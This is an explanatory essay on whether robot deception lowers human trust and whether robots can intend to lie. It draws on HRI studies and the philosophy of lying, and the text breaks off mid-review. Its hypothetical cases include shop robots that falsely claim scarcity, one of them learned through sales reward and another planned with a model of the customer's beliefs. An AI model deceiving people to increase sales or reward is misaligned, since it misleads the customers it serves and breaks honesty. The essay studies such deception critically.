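# Does a robot's deception reduce human trust, and does it matter whether people think the robot meant it?

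## What do deception, intention and trust mean when the speaker is a robot?

Robot deception is behaviour by which a robot leads a person to a false belief, by purpose or design rather than by accident. It is a topic in human-robot interaction (HRI), a field in which engineers, psychologists and philosophers study how people respond to machines that move, talk or work beside them. Some researchers want to keep deception out of robots, while others want to build it in, for example to calm a frightened patient or make a game livelier. Both groups need to know how deception affects people's trust in the robot, and whether it matters that people think the robot did it on purpose.

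In a hypothetical guessing game, a woman can win 20 euros by picking which of two cups hides the money. A small humanoid robot with a camera sits on the table and advises her to pick the left cup. She lifts it, finds nothing, and goes home without the money.

She may think the robot made an error because glare on the table interfered with its camera. She may think it lied, having located the prize under the right cup and named the other one because it scores a point whenever she loses. Or she may suspect that a programmer made the robot give a wrong tip in the fifth round, perhaps to see how she would react. On that reading, the robot is no more a liar than a loaded die is. In all three cases she heard the same word and lost the same 20 euros, and she cannot see what distinguishes them.

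### Error, lie and deception

An honest error is false information or a harmful act that results from a fault or a lack of ability, with no aim to mislead. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and usually makes in order to deceive. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for lying and whether a robot can meet them. Deception is broader than lying, since a robot can mislead without saying anything false. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2024), a review of experiments with deceptive robots, divides the means of deception into showing the false and hiding the truth. For example, a robot shows the false when it points at the wrong cup, and hides the truth when it leaves out a gesture that would reveal the right one.

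Scholars have no agreed definition of deception, as Esposito and colleagues note, and much of the disagreement concerns intention. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as a deliberate and strategic act, and adds that robots cannot deceive in the human sense because people program them to behave in misleading ways. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) focuses instead on the person deceived, who can end up with a false belief although nobody intended it. This approach suits the paper's purpose of judging the harm that robots do, but it is less suited to a study of intent because it does not distinguish a lie from a mistake caused by glare on the robot's camera.

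The philosopher John Danaher takes a position somewhere between them. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he says a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or a human-like gesture, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or a third party's. He defines "end" broadly enough to include the output that even a simple algorithm "aims" to produce, so the definition does not assume that the robot has a mind.

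Under this definition, the wrong tip about the cups is a signal that violates the expectation that an adviser names the right cup, whichever explanation is correct. The explanations differ only in the ulterior end. If glare caused the mistake, there was no such end, so the tip was not deception. It was deception if the robot lied to score a point or the programmer wanted to satisfy a curiosity. Distinguishing these two cases requires asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. Danaher calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano woos a woman through letters that another man presents as his own.

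*Intentionality attribution* is a person's judgement that an agent acted on purpose, whether or not it did. The woman may take an error caused by a faulty camera as malicious, or dismiss a planned trick as a glitch. An experimenter can measure her judgement without deciding what, if anything, the robot intended.

### What a robot deceives about, and for whose benefit

Danaher distinguishes three types of robot deception by what the robot deceives people about. In *external state deception*, the robot misrepresents something outside itself, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment. In *superficial state deception*, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it seems to look at someone but cannot see. In *hidden state deception*, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot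 that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

Danaher doubts that superficial state deception usually counts as deception. He argues that people can judge one another's feelings only by behaviour, so a robot whose behaviour is rich and consistent enough gives them the same kind of evidence. Painted eyes don't meet this standard, because nothing else the robot does supports what they suggest. Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle reply that a simulated feeling is never a feeling. Another critic, Sætra, objects to separating superficial from hidden state deception, because people infer hidden states from superficial ones. Esposito and colleagues agree and merge the two into deception about the robot's own state. The wrong tip about the cups is external state deception, if it is deception at all, and people may not react to it as they would to a secret camera.

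*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), by the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticists Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin, sorts robot deception into eight types by combining three distinctions: whether the robot deceives a human or something else, whether it does so for its own benefit or another's, and whether it deceives through its body or its behaviour. The second distinction is the one that matters for trust. Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, take it from the psychologist Bella DePaulo, separating *self-oriented* deception, which benefits the deceiver, from *other-oriented* deception, which benefits the person deceived. Their examples of other-oriented deception by humans include placebos, rescuers who play down a victim's injuries, and a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, which protects Alzheimer's patients who wander off to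 catch a bus home.

A robot has no use for 20 euros, so the phrase "its own benefit" is imprecise. In a game, it means points. Outside the laboratory, it will often mean the interests of whoever made or owns the robot, which raises the Cyrano question again.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Much of the vocabulary of trust in this field comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust requires having something to lose, and predictability alone is not enough. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, so they don't bring it. Likewise, if the robot named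 the wrong cup every time, the woman could win every round by doing the opposite of what it said, without trusting it.

Whether one party trusts another depends partly on the truster, since some people trust more readily than others. For the rest, Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that people look for:

- *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. An adviser may be good at finding hidden objects and useless at arithmetic.
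- *Benevolence* is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. The more benevolent the adviser, the weaker its motive to lie.
- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a party can be consistently selfish.

Mayer and colleagues restrict this model to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, and it is not obvious that a robot qualifies. In *Trusting social robots* (2022), Sweeney notes that theorists generally reserve trust for persons and speak only of relying on objects. He argues that trust in a social robot must rest on an independent judgement that the product is reliable. Lee and See, whom Esposito, Rossi and colleagues cite in *Trust in deceptive robots* (2024), use a looser definition. They describe trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help someone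 achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. This definition does not require the truster to see the agent as having a will, so it can apply to a machine such as a lift.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman include both ideas in their account of trust. *Performance trust* is confidence that a robot is reliable and competent, and *moral trust* is confidence that it is honest, ethical and well disposed. Performance trust covers ability from the older model, and moral trust covers benevolence and integrity.

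A robot's fault should mainly reduce trust in its competence, while a lie should mainly reduce trust in its integrity. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) illustrates the difference with an accountant who files a client's taxes wrongly, either from ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. The client's loss may be the same, but ignorance counts against the accountant's competence, while intent counts against their integrity. Psychologists have found that people give more weight to good evidence about competence and to bad evidence about integrity. A mathematician who solves a hard problem still seems skilled after a slip in simple addition, but people remember the one exam on which a student cheated and forget the others. This is probably because incompetent people cannot produce brilliant work, whereas dishonest people often tell the truth, so a lie is stronger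 evidence about someone's integrity than a true statement.

The cause of the wrong tip should also affect how widely the woman distrusts the robot. If glare caused it, she has reason to distrust the robot in bright light, but if the robot lied, she has reason to doubt it wherever it stands to gain. Its skill shouldn't reassure her in that case, because a robot that can identify the right cup can also steer her away from it.

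All of this is a prediction based on how people judge other people. To test it on robots, a researcher must keep the harm constant and vary only its apparent source. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) planned such a test in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, using a search game in which a human and a robot collect targets as a team. In one version, the robot sometimes picks up red circles, each of which takes 100 points from the team's score. In the other, it picks up pink triangles, each of which takes 100 points from the team's score and adds 100 to the robot's individual score. They expected people to attribute the red circles to poor performance and the pink triangles to a lack of moral integrity.

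### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way is to ask. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire on which people rate how well each of 20 words or short phrases fits a robot. They arrived at its current form by having 92 people sort 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own making. The items, as *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them, are these:

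| Broad factor | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

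People who think it makes no sense to call a machine "sincere" can tick "Does Not Fit" instead of giving a number. Without that option, they might have to give a low score, which would look the same as a judgment that the robot is dishonest.

The measure has two weaknesses for studying deception. First, Malle and Ullman acknowledge that scores on its dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5. A drop in moral trust after a wrong tip therefore does not by itself show that people saw bad intent, because general annoyance could have lowered every score. Second, *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that Malle and Ullman validated the questionnaire on written descriptions of robots, so it may work less well with a robot in the room.

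Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. They can count how often a person accepts the robot's advice before and after it gives a wrong tip. They can also use the trust game, which economists devised for pairs of people. The player receives, say, ten tokens and gives *x* of them to the robot. The experimenter triples those tokens, and the robot then returns *y* tokens, which may be zero. The player ends with 10 − *x* + *y*. She has to choose *x* before she knows *y*, so her choice indicates how much she is willing to risk on the robot giving tokens back.

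These measures can give different results even when each works properly. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to take a risk, which is different from taking one. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative, or because they see that the other party's interests happen to match their own. A woman with no idea where the prize is may follow a robot she half distrusts because guessing would serve her no better. A player may hand over tokens out of generosity or a taste for gambling. The measures also capture different aspects of trust. Whether people accept a robot's advice depends heavily on how competent it seems, while in a trust game skill matters little and selfishness matters a great deal. Some researchers therefore use several measures at once. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) combined a log of how far participants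 relied on a partner, a trust rating taken during the task, and the Multi-Dimensional Measure.

### How the experiments work

In a *vignette study*, people judge a written scenario without meeting a robot. Rosero, Dula and colleagues had some participants judge a care robot that tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon (*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 2024). In a *live study*, participants interact with a physical robot. Sebo and colleagues used a robot that promised not to freeze its human opponent's spaceship in a tablet game, then froze it. A *Wizard of Oz* study is a live study in which a hidden experimenter controls the robot, as an operator did with a humanoid in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023). In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one version of events, such as a robot that blames a wrong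 button or one that gloats, and the researchers compare the groups.

Each choice has a drawback. Researchers can state outright in a vignette what the robot knew, but the reader loses nothing when it lies. A Wizard of Oz robot can hold conversations that its own software could not manage, but it only seems to act on its own, and participants may correctly suspect that a person is controlling it. A between-subjects design keeps participants from comparing versions and guessing what the study is about, but it needs more of them, because people differ in how readily they trust anyone, and a few very trusting people can skew the result in a small group.

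## Can a robot lie on purpose, or only be used to deceive?

Whether a robot can lie on purpose depends on what a lie is and what a machine would need to intend one. Philosophers disagree about both, and one example illustrates most of their disagreements: a shop robot tells a customer that the coffee machine she is looking at is the last one in stock, when ten remain.

### The conditions for a lie

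Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, lists three conditions that philosophers and linguists often treat as central to lying:

- *Falsity*: the statement is false.
- *Untruthfulness*: the speaker believes that it is false.
- *Intention to deceive*: the speaker means to deceive the hearer by saying it.

Falsity is the most disputed of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner who believes that a comrade is with his cousins tells interrogators that the comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance, the comrade is there. Under the most widely accepted definition of lying, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Ordinary speakers tend to agree. In an experiment by Coleman and Kay that Kneer describes, 70% of participants said that a speaker had lied when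 she meant to deceive and believed her statement was false, even though it was true. A few later findings conflict with this result.

Whether a robot is lying depends more on what its records show than on what is actually in stock. If the robot says a coffee machine is the "last one in stock" when its records show ten, it may be lying even if thieves took nine overnight and the statement is true. If ten machines remain but the records wrongly show one, the same statement is false, but the robot has made an honest error.

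The dispute over whether lying requires an intention to deceive concerns bald-faced lies, which everyone present can see through. In Kneer's example, a married woman leaves the office party with her lover and says she is going home and will drop her colleague off on the way. Everyone at the office knows about the affair, and she knows that they know, so she seems to have no one to deceive. Some philosophers conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive, and others that she did not lie. Most people in experiments call such statements lies but also think the speaker intends to deceive. The shop robot's line does not raise this difficulty, because it helps to sell coffee machines only if customers believe it.

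The encyclopedia's version of the traditional definition is stricter than Kneer's list. It defines lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. If the robot says "There's only one left on the shelf" while the other nine are in the storeroom, it misleads the customer without lying, because its statement is true. A lie also doesn't have to be believed. If the robot falsely says that only one is left in the shop and the customer doesn't believe it, the robot has still lied, if it can lie at all, but it hasn't deceived her.

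The definition also requires a *statement*. Kneer thinks it is clear that artificial agents can utter propositions, but a commonly accepted definition of a statement, which the encyclopedia takes from Chisholm and Feehan, requires more. The speaker must believe that her words have a standard meaning and intend the hearer to see that she is using them that way. By this definition, a talking doll makes no statements, and a robot would need beliefs and intentions to make one, whether honest or not.

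### What an intention needs

Scholars disagree about what an intention is, but according to Kneer, most agree that doing something intentionally requires both a desire, or some similar attitude in favour of doing it, and an awareness that one is doing it. Elizabeth Anscombe held that this awareness must be knowledge, while Donald Davidson thought belief was enough. To deceive intentionally, the shop robot would need the goal of making the customer believe something false and some representation that its words will have this effect. The goal of selling a coffee machine is not enough, since a seller can pursue it by telling the truth.

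Three robots could say the same words and differ on these points.

The *scripted robot* plays the line whenever someone has stood in front of a product for twenty seconds. The shop's owner wrote the line and the rule for when to play it. The robot has no access to the stock records.

The *learning robot* began with several hundred sales phrases and tried them at random. Its software made a phrase more likely whenever a sale followed it, which is why the robot now often says "Last one in stock." It has no stock records either, and nothing in it tracks what customers believe.

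The *planning robot* has the stock count, which is ten, and a model of the customer that estimates what she believes and how likely she is to buy. Before speaking, it runs possible sentences through the model. The model predicts that if the robot says nothing about stock, she will assume there are plenty and buy with a probability of 0.2. If the robot says "last one in stock", the model predicts that she will believe it and buy with a probability of 0.35. No other sentence gives a higher probability, so the robot says this one.

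| Condition | Scripted robot | Learning robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot takes it to be false | No | No | Yes, if storing a count of ten is enough |
| The robot aims at a false belief | No | No, only at sales | Yes, as a means to a sale |
| A human believes it false and intends the deception | Yes, the owner | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |

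The planning robot also aims at sales, but it pursues them by giving the customer a false belief. If its model stopped predicting that she would believe the line, the robot would have no reason to choose it. The false belief is therefore a means to the sale. People intend their means as well as their ends, but not necessarily the side effects they foresee. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that when a machine says "I love you", its makers may foresee that this will deceive people without intending it.

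The learning robot is unusual because it regularly misleads people, though perhaps neither the robot nor any person ever meant it to. Its owner wanted sales and may never have checked which phrases produced them. If she learns from the logs what the robot has been telling her customers and leaves it running, she is not much better than the owner who wrote the script.

### The intentional stance

The two qualified answers in the planning robot's column depend on whether a machine can literally believe that something is false or have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this question by considering how people predict what a system will do. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) summarises the three strategies, or "stances", that he thought they use. In the *physical stance*, people apply laws of cause and effect, as when they expect heated water to boil.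 In the *design stance*, they assume that the system will do what its designers built it to do, as when they press a button on an industrial machine. In the *intentional stance*, they treat the system as having beliefs and desires and work out what these would lead it to do.

The design stance is enough to predict the scripted robot, which speaks when someone stands still for twenty seconds. It also works for the learning robot, which repeats what has sold before. The planning robot is harder to predict this way, because doing so would require tracing a great deal of code. But someone who treats it as wanting a sale and knowing what the customer believes can predict that it will drop the line for a customer who has just walked through the storeroom, and that it will say "We have plenty" to an office manager who wants to buy eight.

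Dennett concluded that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense in which anything has them. On that view, the planning robot intends to deceive.

Critics reply that a description can be useful for predicting something without being true. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it wants anything. Schellen and Wykowska say that social robots do not have beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them, although engineers may program them to act as if they did. Dennett answered that saying a thermostat wants something adds nothing, because a short description of its mechanism predicts its behaviour just as well. He thought such talk was justified when it identified a pattern in behaviour that a description of the mechanism would miss.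 Dennett's test gives sensible results for the three shop robots, but it makes intention a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a robot that learns more and more about its customers begins to deceive them on purpose.

### The functional view

Kneer instead focuses on the machine's internal states. He thinks it is fairly unproblematic to say that artificial agents have informational states, and so can represent things in some limited sense. If so, nothing prevents them from also representing a statement as true or false. They can have goals too, or "quasi-desires". In his view, a system that can plan and has a *theory of mind* (a model of what others know and want) is then, at least on the face of it, capable of deception, because it can purposefully lead someone to believe something it represents as false.

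This view and the intentional stance agree about the planning robot, but they can differ about other robots. A robot might have no customer model, only a huge table that lists a reply for every situation that could arise in the shop. If the table were good enough, the robot would behave just as the planning robot does, and the intentional stance would predict its behavior equally well. But on the functional view the robot would have no intention to deceive, though whoever compiled the table might, because nothing in the robot represents the customer's belief.

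One objection is that the planning robot's "belief" is only a number in a file that has meaning only for the engineers, and that a sale doesn't matter to the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey, who regard robots as machines without minds or experiences, would presumably say that the robot cannot want the customer to believe anything.

A defender of the functional view has a fairly good answer. The number goes up when a delivery arrives, goes down after each sale, and changes what the robot says, so it is more than a label attached by an engineer. The robot also doesn't need to care, because the definition of lying includes belief and intention but not feeling. A shop assistant who says "last one in stock" because his manager told him to has lied, even if he doesn't care whether anyone buys a coffee machine. His goal came from his manager, so the fact that somebody else gave the robot its goal doesn't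 rule out lying either.

This answer does not establish that the robot deserves blame. Kneer treats that as a separate question, noting that people might accept that a robot can lie and still refuse to blame it because they think it lacks any substantial autonomy. He also urges care with rich psychological words such as "wants" and "believes".

The functional view is also hard to apply in practice. The planning robot was easy to judge because its customer model is a separate component that anyone with access to the code can find. But a robot that learns all its behaviour from data may develop something like a customer model without anyone designing it. The learning robot could then become a planning robot, and even its builders might not notice.

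### Deception without intention

Biologists describe many animals as deceptive without supposing that the animals intend to deceive. Some lizards and birds feign death, and some birds use distraction displays to draw predators away from their nests. Bond and Robinson, quoted by Sharkey and Sharkey, define deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Fallis and Lewis use the term *functional deception* for deception that results from evolution rather than intention. Some philosophers have even defined lying by its function. Smith, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts as a lie any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information.

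This notion fits the learning robot better than any other. The robot kept saying "last one in stock" because the phrase raised sales, much as natural selection keeps what works for an animal, and the phrase raised sales because customers believed it. If customers stopped believing it, sales would no longer rise and the robot would gradually stop saying it. A robot making an honest error because of a faulty stock record would keep making it whether or not anyone believed it.

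Sharkey and Sharkey go further and count cases as deception even when the object's function is not to mislead anyone. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls, made as toys, to people with dementia to stir their memories. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed for it. Sharkey and Sharkey consider these residents deceived because the doll's appearance gave them a false belief.

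Sorell and Draper, whom Sharkey and Sharkey are answering, think this sets the threshold far too low. They hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs". In their view Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, deceives nobody, because it can give comfort without anyone trying to pass it off as a real seal. Their objection has some force against the doll example, which seems to involve misunderstanding rather than deceit. Sharkey and Sharkey can answer that a resident who neglects her family for a doll or a robot is no better off if nobody meant to deceive her.

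The objection is weaker against the learning robot, whose false statements are not accidental because they persist only if they mislead. The biological comparison has a different flaw, which is that the robot doesn't benefit from its deception. A bird that feigns death gains by surviving, whereas the shop gets the profit on a coffee machine.

### The robot as an instrument

If a shop profits from its robot's deception, the shop may be the deceiver. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, assumes that robots cannot own their actions and that a human, whether the producer, distributor or owner, is always responsible for them. He compares a social robot to an advanced costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. In his view, instead of saying that a robot deceived someone, people should say that a human used a robot to deceive them. Esposito and colleagues take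 the same position in their review, writing that a robot "cannot technically deceive" but can be an instrument of deception.

Sharkey and Sharkey argue for a similar conclusion from two experiments. Arkin and colleagues reported that their robots had deceived an observer about their route, but a programmer had written that behaviour by hand. Floreano and colleagues let robots evolve by simulated selection, and some began to send misleading signals to other robots without anyone programming them to do so. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that people still chose the situation in which the robots evolved and programmed the objective that decided which of them succeeded.

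The view is right about the scripted robot. The owner knows there are ten coffee machines, wants customers to believe there is only one, and uses a robot to tell them so. The traditional definition allows this because a person can lie to other people through something that is not a person, as when she types false answers into a cash machine.

The view that robot deception is really human deception is harder to apply to robots that learn and plan, because their owners may not have intended to mislead anyone. People can be responsible for an outcome they didn't intend. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she never wanted, but nobody would say that she used the dog to bite someone. If no human intended the customer to form a false belief, calling it human deception means either assuming an intention that didn't exist or no longer requiring deception to be intentional.

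Sætra accepts the second option. He judges deception by its effect on the person deceived, so the deceiver's intentions matter less. He holds a machine's makers responsible even for actions they could not have foreseen, because they chose to build a machine that would act unpredictably. Sharkey and Sharkey set a milder standard, under which developers and sellers bear some of the responsibility if they should have foreseen a harmful deception. An owner who rewards software only for sales and lets it choose what to tell people arguably should have foreseen that it might deceive them harmfully.

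The instrument view is persuasive about who is responsible for the lost money, but it does not show that the planning robot has no intention of its own. Examining the robot's customer model would reveal more about what it would say to the next customer than asking its owner, who may never have thought about stock levels. The instrument view and the functional view are therefore less opposed than they look, because a robot could lie on purpose and its owner could still be responsible, just as an employer can be liable for an employee's lie.

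### The robot as a character

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer give the example of such an employee, a woman hired to serve at a bakery counter. If she cheats a customer, the customer blames her but holds the bakery legally responsible. Clark and Fischer argue that people see most social robots as standing in for someone in this way, except that the robot only *depicts* a server instead of being a real one.

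Clark and Fischer compare robots to a ventriloquist's dummy. A person chatting with a dummy is aware that it is a piece of painted wood, but she also treats it as a prop and uses it to imagine a character who can talk. She plays along with the character while knowing that the ventriloquist is doing the talking. Clark and Fischer think that people treat robots in the same way, and that this explains some puzzling behaviour. When a drinks-serving robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" to three Danes, one of them raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, then turned to her friends and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude if Smooth were a person. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. These answers are less contradictory if the feelings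 belong to the character and it is the machine that can be sold.

People also differ in how willing they are to play along. Clark and Fischer report that 78% of visitors to a Danish concert hall returned the robot Smooth's greeting, but only 40% of participants in a laboratory study returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting.

On this view, all three shop robots are alike because the customer's interpretation of the robot matters, not how its software works. The robot depicts a salesman who may be lying, as Iago lies in *Othello*, but the machine itself intends nothing. The shop is the authority responsible for the performance.

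But Iago lies to Othello, not to the audience, whereas the robot salesman gives a real customer a false belief about how many coffee machines are in the storeroom. Clark and Fischer can reply that characters in interactive depictions do real things. A robot can kick a real ball to a person, so presumably it can also give a person false information. This is correct, but it means that the false information, which is what hurts the customer, is not covered by the pretence. She may play along with the salesman's cheerfulness while taking his report about the stock as a plain statement of fact from the shop. On the depiction view, as on the instrument view, explaining who misled her then requires looking to the authorities behind the robot.

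There is also some doubt about whether people are pretending. Eng and colleagues objected in a commentary that people treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer reply in *On depicting social agents* (2023) that people who credit a gadget with intentions or a mind are using metaphors, and would say no if asked whether it literally had them. Evidence that Kneer cites from his work with Stuart counts against this. Most participants who had attributed knowledge to an artificial agent refused to downgrade it to "knowledge" in scare quotes when given the chance. People also need to know that there is a performance before they can play along. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that an audience familiar with robots can enjoy one as it would a magic show, but they doubt that small children or older people with cognitive limitations are in that position.

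Clark and Fischer in turn criticise the intentional stance for leaving out the maker. Anyone can decide alone to treat a car as stubborn, but with a robot, they argue, people try to work out which mental states its makers meant them to attribute to it. The shop's owner presumably wants customers to see the robot as a helpful salesman, and a customer who sees it as a dishonest one has stopped cooperating.

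### Trust, reliance and betrayal

In her essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's goodwill, so only someone who could have had goodwill towards us can betray us. Immanuel Kant took his walks so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. A wrongly printed shelf label cannot betray us either, because it cannot have goodwill. If a robot is no more than a talking shelf label, it cannot have betrayed the customer who discovers the other nine coffee machines, though she may say that it did.

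Baier's critics have questioned whether trust should be defined by goodwill. Richard Holton observed that a confidence trickster may rely on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. He proposed that to trust is to rely on someone while being ready to feel betrayed if they let us down and grateful if they do not. By that definition, the customer may well have trusted the robot, because trust depends only on her attitude, whether or not that attitude was appropriate. Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone is to rely on them to keep a commitment, so we can trust a person who keeps promises out of duty and doesn't much like us. A robot probably cannot commit itself to anything, but a shop that installs one to answer questions about stock has arguably committed itself to giving honest answers.

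If Baier is right, the customer's feeling still needs an explanation. She may feel betrayed by the shop. In *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) add a third party to the usual pair of user and robot: the "deployer", the person or organisation that the user thinks is responsible for the robot being there. They note that in earlier research a sizeable percentage of people said that concepts such as "benevolence" do not apply to robots, yet a robot's apologies and other social gestures do seem to affect trust. They propose that people direct this kind of trust at the deployer and see the robot as an extension of that person or organisation. The paper reports no experiment, but its proposal would explain why someone who thinks a robot incapable of kindness can still be angry about what it told her. It also agrees with a result from Rosero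 and colleagues, whose participants saw at least hidden state deception, such as a concealed camera, as coming more from the designers than from the robot.

The customer may also be angry with the character. Clark and Fischer describe a study in which 150 women students watched a scene from the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother speaks at a funeral about her daughter's death. About a fifth of them cried. Their sadness was real even though the characters were fictional, and anger at a lying salesman who exists only as a depiction could be just as real. However, the customer also wants her money back, while people who cry at films do not usually ask the characters for anything.

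A third explanation is that the customer was mistaken in assuming the robot meant well. *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2015) treats good intention as something people presuppose when they communicate with other entities, and suggests that this presupposition may be a bias or illusion that social life needs. If the customer presupposed it in the shop, she credited the robot with goodwill without deciding to, and she felt betrayed when she discovered it had none.

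These explanations predict different behaviour. If she blames the shop, she should distrust its human staff as well, and might accept advice from the same model of robot elsewhere. If she blames the robot, she should avoid that model everywhere but still believe the assistant at the till. A report that she "felt deceived" is consistent with both explanations. Terada and Ito, whose work Schellen and Wykowska describe, argued that people who feel deceived by a robot must be attributing an intention to it. But those people may have the owner's intention in mind, and on Sharkey and Sharkey's definition, deception doesn't require any intention.

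In psychology, the customer's judgement matters even if it is wrong. Kneer's experiment suggests that many people will say a robot intended to deceive, and if that belief makes her stay away, the shop loses her business even if the robot only played a recording. In ethics, it also matters whether she is right, because the remedy depends on it. If the line came from a script, the owner lied and owes customers an explanation. If the software selected the line using sales figures, the owner was careless, and the software needs a different reward. If a planner chose it, deleting the line will not be enough, because the robot can look for another false sentence that works as well.

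## Do people think a lying robot means to deceive them?

Most people say a lying robot means to deceive when a written story tells them what the robot believes. It is less certain that they would conclude this from only what the robot said and what they found out later. The clearest evidence comes from a short experiment about a hotel receptionist.

### The hotel receptionist

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He excluded those who failed a check question, answered in under ten seconds or were not native English speakers, which left 333.

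Each participant read one version of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Depending on the version, Ken is either an employee with several years' experience or an advanced robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. He knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want visitors. One Monday, a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel. His answer is false in the versions that 190 participants read. In the versions that the other 143 read, it is true by accident, because Mary has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge.

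Participants then answered yes or no to whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he actually deceived the guest. They also rated how much blame he deserved, from 1 to 7. Kneer published the answers about intention only as a graph, so the percentages for intention below are calculated from his regression coefficients.

| Share who said that Ken ... | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
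|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | about 83% | about 85% | about 97% | about 78% |

When the statement was false, people judged the robot just as they judged the human. When it was true by accident, fewer people said the robot had lied than the human, but the gap of 11 percentage points was not statistically significant. The gap in judgments of intention was significant. Almost everyone thought the human had meant to deceive the guest, while more than a fifth of participants thought the robot had not.

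Most of that gap comes from the answers about the human. When the statement turned out to be true, the share who saw an intention to deceive rose by about 14 points for the human and fell by about 7 for the robot. Kneer does not explain the rise. The order of the questions may have contributed by leading readers to separate trying from succeeding. Fewer than 20% said that Ken had deceived the guest when Mary was out, so the obvious way to say he had done wrong was to say that he meant to deceive. Readers may have been less willing to say this of a robot because they can fault only the intention when an attempt to deceive fails.

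In the false-statement versions, somewhat more people said that Ken lied than that he intended to deceive. One of Kneer's reviewers suggested that the difference came from people who saw the statement as an "indifferent lie", told by someone who does not care whether the hearer believes it.

People's judgments of blame followed the same pattern as their judgments of lying. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement happened to be true, although Ken had done the same thing whether it was true or false. People often judge human wrongdoers more leniently when luck prevents the harm, and here they did the same for the robot.

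However, the story gave readers most of the answer. Readers knew what Ken thought and why he might want to keep the guest away from Mary. A guest at a real desk hears only one sentence. If he meets the manager in the lobby ten minutes later, he learns that the sentence was false, but he has to work out for himself whether the robot was using an old diary, had orders to turn visitors away or decided to put him off. Kneer's experiment shows that people will usually say a robot intended to deceive if they accept that it knew the truth and had a reason to hide it, but not that they would accept those things without being told.

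Two other features of the design probably raised the figures. The story said the robot could make its own decisions, which readers might not have assumed. The questions also had no option for people who thought it made no sense to ask whether a robot intended something. Some of them may have answered yes rather than no because yes was the closest answer to "it did something wrong".

### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a sore back

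Rosero and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour. They analysed answers from 498 participants recruited online, each of whom read one of three stories based on Danaher's three types of robot deception.

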